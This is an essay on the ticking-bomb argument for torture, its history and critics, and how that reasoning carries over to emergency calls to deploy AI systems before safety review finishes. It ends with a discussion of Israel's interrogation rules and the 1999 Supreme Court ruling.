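# Emergency arguments for deploying unvetted AI, and why ticking-bomb reasoning misleads

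## The ticking-bomb argument and its counterpart for AI

The ticking-bomb scenario is a thought experiment in the ethics of torture. A bomb hidden in a city will go off soon, and the police hold a man who knows where it is but will not talk. Many people feel sure that the police should torture him. Some writers and officials go on to make the ticking-bomb argument, which is that because torture would be right in this case, the law should give real governments the power to use it.

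Governments, companies and commentators sometimes make the same kind of argument about artificial intelligence (AI), called here the emergency argument. They say that a crisis is under way, an AI system might help, and the checks that should come first would take too long, so the system should be used without them. Philosophers and lawyers have studied the torture version closely since the 1970s, and much of what they found concerns the form of the reasoning as well as torture.

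### From Bentham to the "war on terrorism"

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism (the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall), defended torture in several manuscripts that he never published. In one of them, from 1804, he imagined that criminals were torturing a hundred innocent people and that the authorities held one man who knew where. Bentham thought it absurd to spare him, writing that "fire and water will not await the slow formalities of justice". He required only a suspicion strong enough to justify an arrest, which is less certainty than most later tellers of the story require. In his manuscripts of the late 1770s, he had also assumed that magistrates would use torture routinely once the law allowed it at all.

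The version with bombs and a clock took shape in the Algerian War of 1954–62, in which France fought the National Liberation Front. In *Torture of terrorists?*, the historian Raphaëlle Branche (2007) describes how French officers defended torture by pointing to the clearest case available, the terrorist who knew where the next bomb was. Jean Lartéguy, a journalist and former paratrooper, put such a scene into his 1960 novel *The Centurions*, in which the captive quickly reveals where the bombs are. The novel had sold more than 400,000 copies in France when Time reviewed the English translation in *The Red Berets*.

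Michael Walzer (1973) brought the case into academic philosophy in *Political Action*. He imagined a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. In the colonial capital, the politician must decide whether to authorize the torture of a rebel leader who "knows or probably knows" where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, although he believes that torture is always wrong. Walzer argued that the politician did what he ought to have done and is still guilty of a moral crime, a predicament he called "dirty hands". The article is about the conscience of a leader who breaks a rule, and Walzer did not use the case to argue for relaxing the rule.

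In *Torture* (1978), Henry Shue considered a different defence, that torture must sometimes be permissible because killing in war is. He replied that the two differ because the torturer's victim is completely in his power, and morality forbids attacks on the defenceless even in combat. He also distrusted the bomb story as a guide to anything, remarking that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Luban later made this remark the subject of *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2008).

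After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the ticking-bomb story became part of American political debate. *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, by the legal philosopher David Luban (2005), gives several examples. By mid-November 2001, 32 per cent of Americans surveyed favoured torturing terror suspects. Alan Dershowitz, a prominent defence lawyer, reported that nearly everyone in his audiences raised a hand in support of non-lethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, and he proposed that judges issue torture warrants. Senator Charles Schumer argued that most of his colleagues would back torture to find the bomb.

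Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, listed many people who had used the ticking-bomb example, including an Argentine general who defended the torture of the regime's opponents with a story about a bomb in an apartment building. Nearly everyone on her list justified torture in at least some cases. The only exception she knew of was the American lawyer Charles Black, writing in 1961. Hall (2022), in *Torture and Ticking Bombs*, notes that Boris Johnson and Theresa May were among the British politicians who invoked the scenario in evidence to a parliamentary committee.

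### Six premises

The story persuades partly because its teller has already settled everything that a real official would have to find out. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (2007), a campaigning guide, lists ten assumptions behind it. For present purposes they reduce to six:

1. **The threat is real.** Someone has planned a particular attack that will kill many people, and the authorities know it.
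2. **It is imminent.**
3. **This person has the information.** The police hold the right man, and what he knows would stop the attack.
4. **The act will extract it in time.** He will talk, he will tell the truth, and someone will reach the bomb before it explodes.
5. **Nothing else will.** Ordinary questioning, searches, wiretaps and evacuation would all fail.
6. **The act will stay a single act.** The situation is isolated, and torture will not become a habit.

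The Association also counts the torturer's motive among the assumptions: he wants to save lives and wants nothing else.

Some of these premises are in tension. The explosion must be far enough away in time for torture to work and for the bomb squad to cross the city, but too soon for the police to clear the area or question the man humanely. As the Association points out, every extra hour for torture to work is also an extra hour for the alternatives. The second premise therefore holds only within a narrow period, and a storyteller can easily set the case within it.

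The first five premises describe the emergency, and in principle an investigator could check them at the time. The sixth is a prediction about what officials will do in later cases, when different people may be making the decision and the facts may be less clear.

### From one case to a policy

The full ticking-bomb argument is that torture would be permissible in a case where all six premises hold, so it is false that one must never torture, and therefore law and policy should allow torture in emergencies.

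The first inference is hard to resist, and much of the argument's force in debate comes from it. According to Scheppele, once someone admits that enough lives could outweigh the method, the discussion turns to how serious the consequences have to be. Luban compares winning that admission to getting a vegetarian to eat one little oyster, after which only "haggling about the price" remains.

The second inference is much weaker. Whether an act is right in an extreme emergency is a different question from whether the law should permit it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on torture treats the two separately. Mayerfeld reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan believes torture is permissible in principle, perhaps even required, in a small number of cases. McMahan still supports an absolute legal ban, because he believes governments cannot authorize torture for those cases without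 causing its wider use.

Crooked Timber's *The ticking bomb problem* (2004), a post on an academic blog, argues that an official who breaks such a ban should lose their job and spend some time in prison, even if the danger was proven and immediate and the official confessed at once. Courts might hear a plea in mitigation under those conditions.

Defenders of an exception must also argue either that lawmakers can write a rule that admits the true emergencies and keeps out nearly everything else, or that a regulated exception, even one that lets in some cases that aren't emergencies, is better than a ban that people will break in secret. Dershowitz relied on the second claim. He expected interrogators to torture in a real ticking-bomb case whatever the law said, and he argued that a warrant would at least leave a record and make someone accountable. This is a serious argument, and its weak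 point, if it has one, is how officials behave once warrants exist. The bomb story contains no information about that. Luban's central complaint is that people use an intuition about one desperate act to justify a standing practice with its own staff, training and procedures.

The same reasoning can be applied to things other than torture. Edward Hall calls torture, in the example, a placeholder for "immoral but effective action". In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, a blog post that shares its title with Luban's essay, Gelman found the same pattern in the dispute over government access to encryption keys. Officials kept asking what would happen if kidnappers took a little girl and the police could not decrypt the messages that gave her location. The only principled answer this question left privacy advocates was that the child should die, which they could hardly say.

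In the AI version of the argument, safety review is the rule to be broken. Shue, Luban and the other critics wrote about torture and did not discuss AI testing in these works, so most of the application to AI that follows is a new extension of their reasoning and does not carry their authority. The rules also differ, because the UN Convention against Torture allows no exception for war or any other public emergency, whereas a safety review only requires that a system be checked before it is used.

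### Safety review and unvetted AI

Safety review means any check of an AI system that a law, a contract or the developer's own policy requires before use. In 2026 it takes five main forms.

The developer is usually the first to test a new model. Staff at the large AI companies measure whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or give real help with a biological weapon. They also test the model's safeguards by attacking them, and compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety policy. The company chooses much of the detail of these tests and can change it.

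Outside evaluators, often non-profit research groups, run further tests before or around release. They depend on the developer for access and time. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, largely by agreement with the companies.

Conformity assessment is a legal procedure in which a supplier shows that a product meets set requirements before putting it on the market. The EU's AI Act requires it for uses it classes as high-risk, once those duties apply. Some suppliers may assess their own products, while others need an independent body to do so. Armed forces do their own test and evaluation, in which testers try a system under conditions similar to its mission and record how it fails.

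Each check answers a different question. A model may pass every test for help with weapons while nobody has examined how it behaves with control of a hospital's servers. For that reason "unvetted" has to cover more than systems that no one has tested. An AI system is unvetted if any of the following is true:

- Someone skipped its review altogether.
- Someone cut the review short and put the system into use before the reviewers had finished.
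- The reviewers objected, and someone with more authority overruled them.
- The system passed a review, but for a different use.

The first two often result from a waiver, an official decision to skip a required check in a particular case. The fourth is the easiest to miss because the system has been approved, but for something else. An unvetted system may turn out to be safe, but the people using it do not yet have the evidence that the review was supposed to give them.

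### The hospital networks

Suppose an attack is shutting down hospital networks across a country. Malicious software spreads from one hospital to the next and locks the machines it reaches. Doctors cannot open patient records, laboratories deliver results by hand, and ambulances drive past the nearest emergency department to find one that can take patients.

A company has built a repair agent, an AI system that can work in many hospitals at once, entering their damaged networks with an administrator's powers, removing the malicious software and restoring the machines. It has done well in the company's own tests. An outside evaluator needs ten more days to test how the agent behaves on networks connected to medical equipment and whether the attackers could trick it into working for them. The health minister asks the company to release it tonight.

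The case for saying yes rests on the same six premises:

1. **The threat is real.** The attack is as serious as the first reports suggest.
2. **It is imminent.** Patients will come to grave harm within the ten days that the review still needs.
3. **This agent has the ability.** The agent's competence takes the place of the captive's knowledge: it can repair these networks, and not only the ones in the company's laboratory.
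4. **Release will work in time.** The agent will restore the hospitals quickly and will not do worse damage on the way.
5. **Nothing else will.** Human repair teams, backups and tools that have already passed review are too slow. So is staged access, in which a few approved hospitals would use the agent first while the review continued.
6. **The release will stay a single release.** The company will withdraw the agent once the networks are running, finish the review, and not treat the episode as a precedent.

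In the bomb story, the police may be wrong about the plot or the man, but everyone can see the emergency in the hospitals. This makes the minister's request harder to refuse than a request to torture a suspect. The open questions are about the AI agent, and the unfinished review is meant to answer them.

The AI argument also moves from a single case to a policy in the same way. If the company agrees and the agent works, someone may then propose a clause in a law or in the company's safety policy that allows a waiver in any "national cyber emergency". The drafter cannot know which system the clause will release or what threat it will be used against.

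Some proposals go further and drop the deadline. They can treat a race with a rival company or country as an emergency with no stated end, so that every week of review counts as a week lost. Luban saw a similar move in the torture debate. He observed that if al-Qaeda is itself the ticking bomb, then any intelligence that helps to defeat it fits the scenario, without anyone having to find an actual bomb.

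## Which objections to the ticking-bomb argument carry over to AI

Critics of the ticking-bomb argument object both to torture and to the way people reason from the story to a policy. The objections to torture don't apply to a hospital repair agent. The objections to the reasoning concern what officials know in an emergency and how organizations behave afterward, and they might apply to any rule that someone wants to suspend in a crisis. Each still needs to be checked against the AI case, because several depend on how wrong torture is.

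### The wrong done to the victim

Luban asks why people who tolerate bombing in war, which burns and maims far more victims, feel a special horror of torture. His answer is that the torturer deliberately inflicts pain on one captive, at close quarters, to break his spirit, a relationship Luban calls "tyranny in microcosm". *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld, 2008) argues that torture is wrong in every case the real world could present. At the very least, Mayerfeld thinks, nobody may torture without full certainty that the captive took part in the attack and is withholding information that would save lives. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would not be enough, since courts that apply that standard still send innocent people to prison.

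When a company skips a test, nobody stands in this relationship to anyone else. If the company releases the repair agent tonight and it works perfectly, skipping the ten days of review has injured no one. If the agent shuts down a ventilator, the patient has a grave complaint against the company and the minister, but the complaint is about the risk they took and the harm that followed. Exposing patients to a risk without asking them is arguably a wrong in itself, but an absolute ban cannot cover a wrong that nobody can avoid. The attack on the networks already endangers the same patients, and any choice the minister makes, including waiting, leaves some of them at risk.

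Buha's *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing* separates two arguments for banning torture without exception. Deontologists, who judge acts by the duties and rights involved, forbid torture because it violates the victim's rights. Rule utilitarians, who favor the rules that would produce the most happiness if everyone followed them, forbid it because a permission would lead to too many mistakes and would spread. Only the rule-utilitarian argument applies to AI. A testing rule without exceptions can still be defended, but only by showing that exceptions would do more harm than good, and the answer may differ between a spelling checker and an agent that controls hospital servers.

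Mayerfeld's demand for full certainty also does not carry over to AI, because he based it on the wrongness of torturing an innocent person. Engineers and doctors routinely act without full certainty.

Scheppele's objection to the ticking-bomb hypothetical does not carry over to AI in its original form. She objected that it shifts the question from whether to torture to how much must be at stake, which can draw people who hold an absolute ban into giving it up. Hardly anyone treats safety review as an absolute, however. A developer that tests a small update for a day and a new model for a month has already accepted that the question is how much review is needed. Her narrower complaint, that the "urgency and immensity" of the war on terrorism decided the matter on their own, does carry over. A minister who describes dying patients gives a reason to want the agent to work, but no evidence that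 it will.

The philosopher Fritz Allhoff defended the hypothetical at book length in *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture* (2012). Thaler (2016), in *A Pragmatist Defence of the Ban on Torture*, classes the book as act-utilitarian, which means it judges each act by its own consequences. Allhoff answers the complaint that ticking bombs are unrealistic by saying that a thought experiment does not have to be realistic. It isolates one question, whether torture could ever be permissible, much as a physicist leaves out friction to study motion. This is a good reply to an absolutist, because even an imaginary counterexample defeats a principle that claims to hold in every possible case.

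Almost no one believes that AI must be tested before release in every conceivable case. A story about an agent that is certain to work, released minutes before a disaster, therefore establishes only what most people already accept, that skipping review could be right in some conceivable case. Defenders of the emergency argument still have to say how likely the agent is to work and how much harm the delay would cause.

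### What officials can know

In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue named two ways a story can mislead. Idealization adds favourable features that real cases lack, and abstraction leaves out unfavourable features that real cases have.

The hypothetical's main unrealistic assumption is certainty. A novelist can tell readers who planted the bomb and even what he is thinking, and Mayerfeld suggests that the hypothetical wrongly assumes policymakers can know as much. Luban calls this assumption cheating and proposes more realistic questions. The authorities have a man who may know about a plot that may exist. Should they torture him if the chance that he knows something is one in two, or one in a hundred? What if one of fifty captives has the information, and nobody knows which?

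Real cases can seem more certain in hindsight than they were at the time. In 1995 the Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker, who revealed a plot to blow up eleven American airliners. Dershowitz made the story famous as an example of torture that worked. But Luban points out that the police tortured the man for weeks, and nearly killed him, without knowing of any such plot or whether he had anything to tell them. Mayerfeld adds that the plot was also in computer files the police had taken from the man's apartment when they arrested him.

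According to Mayerfeld, there is no verified ticking-bomb case in the long history of counter-terrorism. He also warns that reported successes come from a much larger number of cases, including many in which the person tortured knew nothing.

The warning about hindsight largely applies to AI too. Suppose a company releases an untested system in a crisis and it works. People who retell the story will tend to assume the company knew it would work. To judge the decision fairly, they would need to know what the company's engineers believed at the time, what approved tools could have done, and how many other untested systems failed but went unreported.

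The lack of verified ticking-bomb cases, however, is a finding about interrogation and does not carry over to AI. Attackers have shut down computer networks, and software has repaired them. The AI emergency is therefore less fanciful than the bomb, but how often an untested system has changed the outcome is a separate empirical question.

People accept the bomb story, Mayerfeld thinks, because each element resembles something that has happened, and they do not notice how unlikely the elements are in combination. Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the doubts add up. Take the five conditions that describe the emergency, from a real threat to the lack of any alternative. Suppose an official is 80 per cent sure of each one, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all five hold is the product:

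0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

An official who is fairly confident at every step should therefore see about a two-in-three chance that at least one condition fails. If the official is 90 per cent sure of each condition, the chance that all of them hold is 59 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure that all of them hold, the official would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each. The conditions need not be independent, because each figure already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Buha counts seven judgments that an interrogator has to get right, including whether the captive's answers are true. At 80 per cent each, the chance of getting all seven right is 21 per cent.

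In the hospital example, the attack and its urgency are certain, so those two conditions are at 100 per cent. With the other three still at 80 per cent, the product is 51 per cent. An official who is right about the emergency therefore has only slightly better than an even chance of being right about the remedy.

A defender can answer that a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe is well worth taking. Luban anticipates this reply in the case of torture. A one per cent chance of saving a thousand lives saves ten on average, so he asks whether that would permit torturing nine people. He treats the question as a reason not to settle the morality of torture by adding up harms and benefits.

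Critics of the emergency argument for AI cannot object, as critics of torture do, that weighing probabilities against lives is degrading. Regulators do this whenever they decide how long to test a medicine, and there is nothing degrading in it. Critics have to answer the argument's defenders with a fuller calculation that includes the harm an untested system might do.

### When skipping review is the better bet

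Suppose the company must either release the agent tonight or wait until the review is complete. The choice depends on six quantities:

- *B* is the benefit if the agent averts the harm, over and above what approved tools would achieve.
- *p* is the chance that the agent averts the harm.
- *d* is the share of the benefit that waiting for the review would lose.
- *r* is the chance that the agent has a serious defect.
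- *c* is the chance that the review would catch the defect.
- *H* is the harm that the defect would do in use.

If the company skips the review, it can expect a benefit of *pB* and a harm of *rH*, so the expected value is:

*pB* − *rH*

If it waits, it keeps only the fraction 1 − *d* of the benefit. In return, a defect does harm only when the reviewers miss it, which has the probability 1 − *c*. The expected value is then:

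(1 − *d*)*pB* − *r*(1 − *c*)*H*

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *dpB* − *rcH*. Skipping the review is therefore better than reviewing first only if:

*d* · *p* · *B* > *r* · *c* · *H*

The left side is the benefit delay would destroy, and the right side is the harm the review would prevent. The claim that people die with every month of delay is an estimate of only the left side. The severity of the crisis mainly affects *B*, while the other five quantities are largely about the agent and the review.

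Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 100 lives and *H* is 400, because the agent works in many hospitals at once and a defect could do more damage than the attack. Suppose also that the reviewers would catch four in five serious defects, so *c* is 0.8.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *r* | Lives lost by waiting (*dpB*) | Lives saved by review (*rcH*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting loses some of the benefit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18 | 32 | Review first |
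| Waiting loses nearly all of it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 54 | 32 | Skip review |
| The assumptions of the bomb story | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Skip review |

The last row shows what the storyteller has done. The act is sure to work, so *p* is 1. The bomb will explode before anyone can check anything, so *d* is 1. The police certainly have the right man, so *r* is 0. With these values the condition shrinks to *B* > 0, and any benefit at all is enough. Since *c* and *H* have dropped out, the audience has no occasion to ask how bad a mistake would be or whether a check would have found it. (For torture the formula would also need a term for the wrong done to the captive, which no amount of checking could reduce.)

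The middle row is the best reply available to defenders of the emergency argument. The agent in that row is as risky as the one above it, with a one-in-ten chance of a serious defect, but waiting would lose nearly all the good it could do, and people would die if a company insisted on finishing the review. With these figures, skipping the review becomes the better choice once *d* passes about 0.53. The critics' objections give no reason to deny this, and a testing rule that left no way to respond to such a case would need a strong defence.

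Urgency alone does not justify skipping the review. If a defect would kill 800 people instead of 400, the review would save 64 lives, more than waiting could lose even if *d* were 1. Skipping the review must also be better than leaving the agent unused, which requires *pB* to exceed *rH*. This is true in the middle row, where *pB* is 60 and *rH* is 40, but not if *H* is 800.

The formula assumes that the company can repair any defect the reviewers find, at no cost and with no further delay, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Both assumptions make review look better than it is. The formula also assumes that review reveals nothing about *p*, which understates the value of review, because testers often discover that a system does not work at all. It also omits staged access, such as a trial in three hospitals, which might secure part of the benefit at a small fraction of the risk.

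The most serious difficulty is estimating *r*, the chance of a defect. An outsider can estimate *B* and *d* by looking at the crisis, but the purpose of the review is to find out whether the system has a defect. Someone who wants to skip the review must guess *r*, usually by relying on what the company that built the system says.

### From one release to many

The formula also leaves out the decision's effect on later decisions. This is what Shue means by abstraction, since the storyteller omits the institution that would have to carry out the act. Luban asks who will train the torturers, whether companies will compete to make the equipment, and whether doctors will specialize in keeping captives alive until they talk. In *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* (2007), the philosopher Bob Brecher used this point against people who defend torture by its consequences. Quick and effective torture would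 take a professional, so a state that wants one available in an emergency must have trained and employed him long before. The calculation must therefore include the consequences of having such a profession.

Only part of this objection applies to AI. Skipping a test takes no training and does not harden the person who does it. Institutions might still grow up around waivers, but they would be more mundane. A ministry would have a waiver form and an office to process it. Suppliers might start to plan delivery dates assuming they will get a waiver, and evaluators might lose staff as fewer systems reach them.

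Luban's account of how organizations divide up responsibility does carry over. In the ticking-bomb story, one person agonizes over the decision and carries it out, but in a real organization a superior decides and a subordinate acts. Luban cites the sociologist Robert Jackall's finding that superiors push details down the hierarchy, partly to spare themselves "guilty knowledge". A minister might sign a waiver for "hospital recovery tools" while an engineer decides which machines an AI agent may control, and the minister may never hear that nobody has tested the agent near medical equipment. Scheppele asks whether any rules could restrict a large bureaucracy's use of torture to cases like the one in the story, and the same question therefore applies to waivers.

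Critics also expect any exception to spread. Buha describes several ways this might happen if torturing terrorists were permitted. Officials might use torture more often against terrorism, or extend it to kidnapping and the drug trade. Other countries might copy the policy, and laws that protect the human body might weaken once the ban that symbolizes them is gone. The last seems unlikely for AI, since no testing rule has such symbolic importance. The others are plausible. A waiver for hospitals this year is a precedent for banks next year, and a company whose rival has skipped a review can argue that waiting would leave it behind.

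A skipped review can be completed later, whereas torture can't be undone. Evaluators can finish their tests while the agent is running. If they find a fault, the company can switch the agent off, provided it runs on the company's own servers. An exception that lets the review continue is therefore much easier to defend than one that ends it. This advantage disappears if the company has published the model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies.

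People can also get round a rule without an exception, by redefining its terms. Thaler describes how some writers, instead of proposing warrants, defined a milder category of "torture lite" that would fall outside the ban. The political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain, for example, objected to using one word for both a slap in the face and a beating that nearly kills. The equivalent for AI would be to call a two-day check a safety review, so that nobody would need a waiver. The strictness of any rule about emergencies therefore depends on how it defines a review.

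Mayerfeld argues that someone who believes they face a ticking bomb is very probably wrong, because real ones are so rare and people overestimate their own certainty. He gives no figures, but the reasoning is the same as for a medical test for a rare disease, and it also applies to emergency waivers for AI. Suppose officials receive 1,000 requests to skip a review, and only 10 are genuine, in the sense that skipping would be better than reviewing first. Suppose also that the officials are wrong about 10 per cent of the genuine requests and 10 per cent of the others. They would approve 9 of the 10 genuine requests and 99 of the 990 others. Only 9 of the 108 waivers, about 8 per cent, would go to genuine requests, even though the officials decide correctly 90 per cent of the time.

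How much harm this does depends on how serious the mistakes are. In the hospital figures, skipping vetting saves 22 lives on balance when waiting would lose nearly all the benefit, and loses 14 when waiting would lose only some of it. If every request resembled one of these two cases, the 9 good waivers would save 198 lives and the 99 bad ones would lose 1,386. A rule that refused every request would do better, even though it would wrongly refuse all ten genuine emergencies. Rule utilitarians defend the torture ban with a similar argument, which doesn't rely on anything specific to torture.

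Whether the exception saves lives overall depends on how many requests are genuine. If one in ten were, half the waivers would go to real emergencies, and the exception in the hospital example would save lives overall. It would break even if about 39 per cent of waivers went to real emergencies. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule framed the torture debate as the same choice, between a fixed rule and a more flexible standard, and Buha reports that they favoured a standard that sometimes allows torture.

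For AI, the share of genuine requests could be higher than one in a hundred, because some emergencies are obvious to everyone. But it could also fall over time, because the company asking for a waiver often stands to gain from the release, and every approval encourages someone with a weaker case to apply. Officials may also be less than 90 per cent accurate, since frightened people misjudge risks. Mayerfeld cites a survey taken shortly after the September 2001 attacks in which the average American put their own chance of being injured in a terrorist attack over the next year at 20 per cent.

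A strict rule does not have to be permanent. Thaler credits the philosopher Richard Rorty with the point that people can regard a conviction as fallible and still refuse to give it up in extraordinary circumstances. Lawmakers could treat testing rules the same way, revising them between emergencies but refusing to suspend them during one.

### Permission beforehand or judgment afterwards

Dershowitz and the legal scholar Oren Gross both accept that an official may one day feel compelled to torture, but they disagree about what the law should do. In a HuffPost piece, Dershowitz quoted his earlier statement that he is against torture "as a normative matter" and would like to see less of it. In *Tortured Reasoning*, Dershowitz (2004) started from the claim that the United States was already using non-lethal torture, and he wanted warrants to bring it under control.

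In Times Higher Education's *When torture is the least evil of terrible options*, Alan Dershowitz proposed that in the United States the President, the Secretary of Defence or the Chief Justice would sign a torture warrant. He expected torture to become rarer if such an official had to take public responsibility for it. As far as he knew, the extraordinary situation he had in mind had never arisen. Showing that ticking bombs do not occur therefore does not refute his argument, which rests on how officials behave when they believe they have found one.

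One common objection to torture warrants, that they give legal standing to something no law should permit, depends on the nature of torture, so it does not apply to waiving tests. Dershowitz's prediction that people will break a ban in a crisis anyway is more believable for AI than for torture. Hospital staff whose computers are down will probably try whatever tool they can get, and if every untested tool is forbidden they will keep quiet about it. A waiver signed by a named senior official, covering one system and one purpose and with an expiry date, is a better idea than a torture warrant. It would still leave the problem of mistaken approvals, and the official would still be in a hurry and hear mainly from people who want the release. It would help if the official also had to hear from the evaluators whose work the waiver cuts short.

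As an alternative, Gross proposed in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?* (2004) to keep the ban on torture absolute and give no permission in advance. An official who believes that only torture will prevent a catastrophe may decide to break the law, but must then admit it openly and let the public judge. A prosecutor might bring charges, a jury might acquit, or a president might grant a pardon. Because the outcome is uncertain, Gross expects that only an official who is very sure torture is necessary will take the risk. Dershowitz sometimes comes close to this position. In WQCS's *Rules Should Govern Torture, Dershowitz Says* (2006), he suggested that a president who thinks torture essential should sign a warrant that says "I'm taking responsibility for breaking the law". But that president would have a warrant before the torture began, while Gross's official would act without one.

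Mayerfeld doubts that a ban can stay strict while people believe that breaking it is sometimes right, because they will take a moral permission as an instruction to break the law. His example is the retired American general James Marks, who told CNN that torture should be illegal as a policy but that officials might still have to use it. Mayerfeld was replying to McMahan, but the doubt applies equally to Gross.

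Gross's proposal works best for AI where a statute requires the review and a court can punish whoever ignores it. The company would release the agent, disclose which parts of the review were unfinished, and answer for the decision later. If the only rule is the company's own safety policy, the company would judge itself. Gross also relies on an individual's fear of prison, whereas a large company may treat a fine as a business expense.

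The public would tend to judge by results as well. In the first row of the hospital table, skipping the review leads to 14 more deaths on average. But nine times in ten the agent has no serious defect, and more often than not it repairs the networks. Most companies that made this mistake would therefore look prudent afterwards, and people would cite their stories, along with the one about the airliners, as evidence for the next exception. To guard against this, an inquiry would have to ask what the company knew on the night, including what the evaluators had told it, and investigate both the releases that went well and those that went badly.

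## What happened when states acted on the argument

The last of the six premises, that the act will stay a single act, is testable only by watching officials over years. Israel has an unusually full public record, since its government wrote rules for using force on suspects, its Supreme Court reviewed them more than once, and human rights groups counted cases. In Frankfurt in 2002, by contrast, a senior police officer broke a ban that had no exceptions, recorded his reasons and stood trial.

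### The Landau rules

In 1987 a commission led by Moshe Landau, a retired president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated how the Shin Bet, the country's domestic security service, interrogated people suspected of terrorism. According to a JTA news report from the time, *Report Finds Shin Bet Used Coercion to Extract Confessions*, the commission found that Shin Bet officials had been lying to courts about how they obtained confessions, and that this had been policy since 1971. Under Israeli law, a public servant who used force to extract information faced three years in prison. Israel was therefore in roughly the situation Dershowitz warns of, where interrogators use force despite a legal ban and nobody is held accountable.

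In the *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* (1987), the commissioners chose to regulate the practice. They told interrogators to rely mainly on long questioning and deception, but wrote that where these failed, "a moderate degree of physical coercion cannot be avoided". They found a legal basis in the necessity defence, which frees people from criminal liability for an offence that was immediately necessary to prevent serious harm, if they had no other way to prevent it.

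The commissioners also wanted safeguards. A secret part of their report set out what interrogators could do, and a committee of ministers later revised these rules from time to time. The commissioners recommended that the State Comptroller inspect the interrogation unit, according to an official report that HaMoked, an Israeli legal aid organization for Palestinians, has published.

From the start, the Landau Commission permitted force in more cases than the ticking-bomb scenario covers. It did not require an imminent attack, and accepted force when an attack was only potential but could come at any moment. In *The Landau Commission Report* (1989), the Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer also pointed out that the commissioners had used the necessity defence, which excuses people who have already acted, to license future acts as well.

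### How widely interrogators used force

The human rights organization B'Tselem (1992) interviewed 41 Palestinians about their interrogations. The authorities had not suspected any of them of the kind of terrorism the commissioners had in mind, and charged only 12 of the 26 they had released. The interviews cannot show how common this was, but they show that interrogators were already using force outside the cases meant to justify it.

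*Routine Torture*, a later B'Tselem report by Yuval Ginbar (1998), drew on official sources, lawyers and other organizations to estimate that the Shin Bet interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them, or at least 850 people. The percentage matches the files of HaMoked, which handled 155 interrogation cases in 1996 and 1997 and had clear information about the methods used in 109 of them. In 93 of the 109, interrogators had at least bound the person painfully, cut off sight and hearing with a sack and loud music, and prevented sleep.

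The figure of 850 is 85 per cent of the lower estimate of interrogations; the same percentage of the higher estimate would be 1,275. The estimate's main weakness is its sample, because people who went to HaMoked for help may have been treated worse than those who did not. In 1994, Human Rights Watch reported about 4,000 to 6,000 interrogations a year, but that count included interrogations not conducted by the Shin Bet.

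The state did not deny using most of these methods, but it denied that they were torture, and its lawyers told a United Nations committee that their effect was merely unpleasant. It described violent shaking, the harshest of them, as exceptional. Yet Ginbar quotes a UN investigator, according to whom Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said in 1995 that interrogators had shaken 8,000 people. That is a large number for a method described as exceptional, although the quotation does not give the period, so we cannot calculate an annual rate.

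Ginbar's report also describes the case of Omar Ghaneimat, who drove workers for a living and was 45 when soldiers arrested him in April 1997. The State Attorney's Office told the Supreme Court that he belonged to an active faction of Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement. After weeks of shackling and forced kneeling, he pleaded guilty to having hidden a rifle about three years earlier and was sentenced to ninety days. The surgeon who later operated on his knee assessed his permanent disability at ten per cent.

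A Justice Ministry official examined Ghaneimat's complaint and accepted that the shackling had apparently caused the visible wounds. He recommended no action against the interrogators, because they had followed approved procedures and had strong reason to think that Ghaneimat's information would prevent attacks. His letter also described directives already in force, which show that officials expected interrogators to shackle detainees repeatedly. Interrogators were to put sweat bands under the shackles when a detainee's wrists showed marks, use leg irons on the wrists of large men, and file down the edges of the handcuffs in sensitive cases.

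### The 1999 ruling

For years the Supreme Court dealt with petitions one at a time. In November 1996 a detainee named Muhammad Hamdan asked it to forbid the use of force against him. The Shin Bet agreed to a temporary order, saying it did not intend to use force at that stage. A day later it asked the judges to lift the order. They did so that evening, after seeing secret evidence that Hamdan could help prevent a disaster, and added that they were not permitting anything illegal.

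Nine justices of the Supreme Court of Israel considered the general question in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). The state made a serious case. Terrorist attacks had killed 121 people and injured 707 between January 1996 and mid-May 1998. After breaking up and interrogating one cell, the authorities found a bomb identical to the one its members had used to kill three women in a Tel Aviv café. The state maintained that shaking suspects had prevented murderous attacks, that interrogators had to consider alternatives first, and that only officers of a certain rank could approve it. It acknowledged that one man had died after being shaken, and attributed his death to an extremely rare complication. Ami Ayalon, then head of the Shin Bet, called shaking essential in an affidavit, according to JTA's *High Court in Israel to Hear Petitions on Shaking Prisoners*.

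The justices recorded these claims without deciding whether lawful questioning would have worked as well. They then ruled against the state, holding that Shin Bet interrogators had the same powers as ordinary police officers and could not shake suspects, force them to crouch on their toes, tie them to a tilted chair or keep them awake to break them. The government also could not base standing rules on the necessity defence, which the justices described as covering "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". Parliament would have to pass a law to give interrogators such powers, and it has never done so.

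Under the ruling, an interrogator who faced charges might still plead necessity. The justices were prepared to accept that "immediately necessary" described the interrogator's act and not the danger. The defense could therefore apply even if a bomb was due to explode in several weeks, as long as it was certain to explode and nothing else would prevent it. The justices also said that the Attorney General could set himself guidelines on when not to prosecute.

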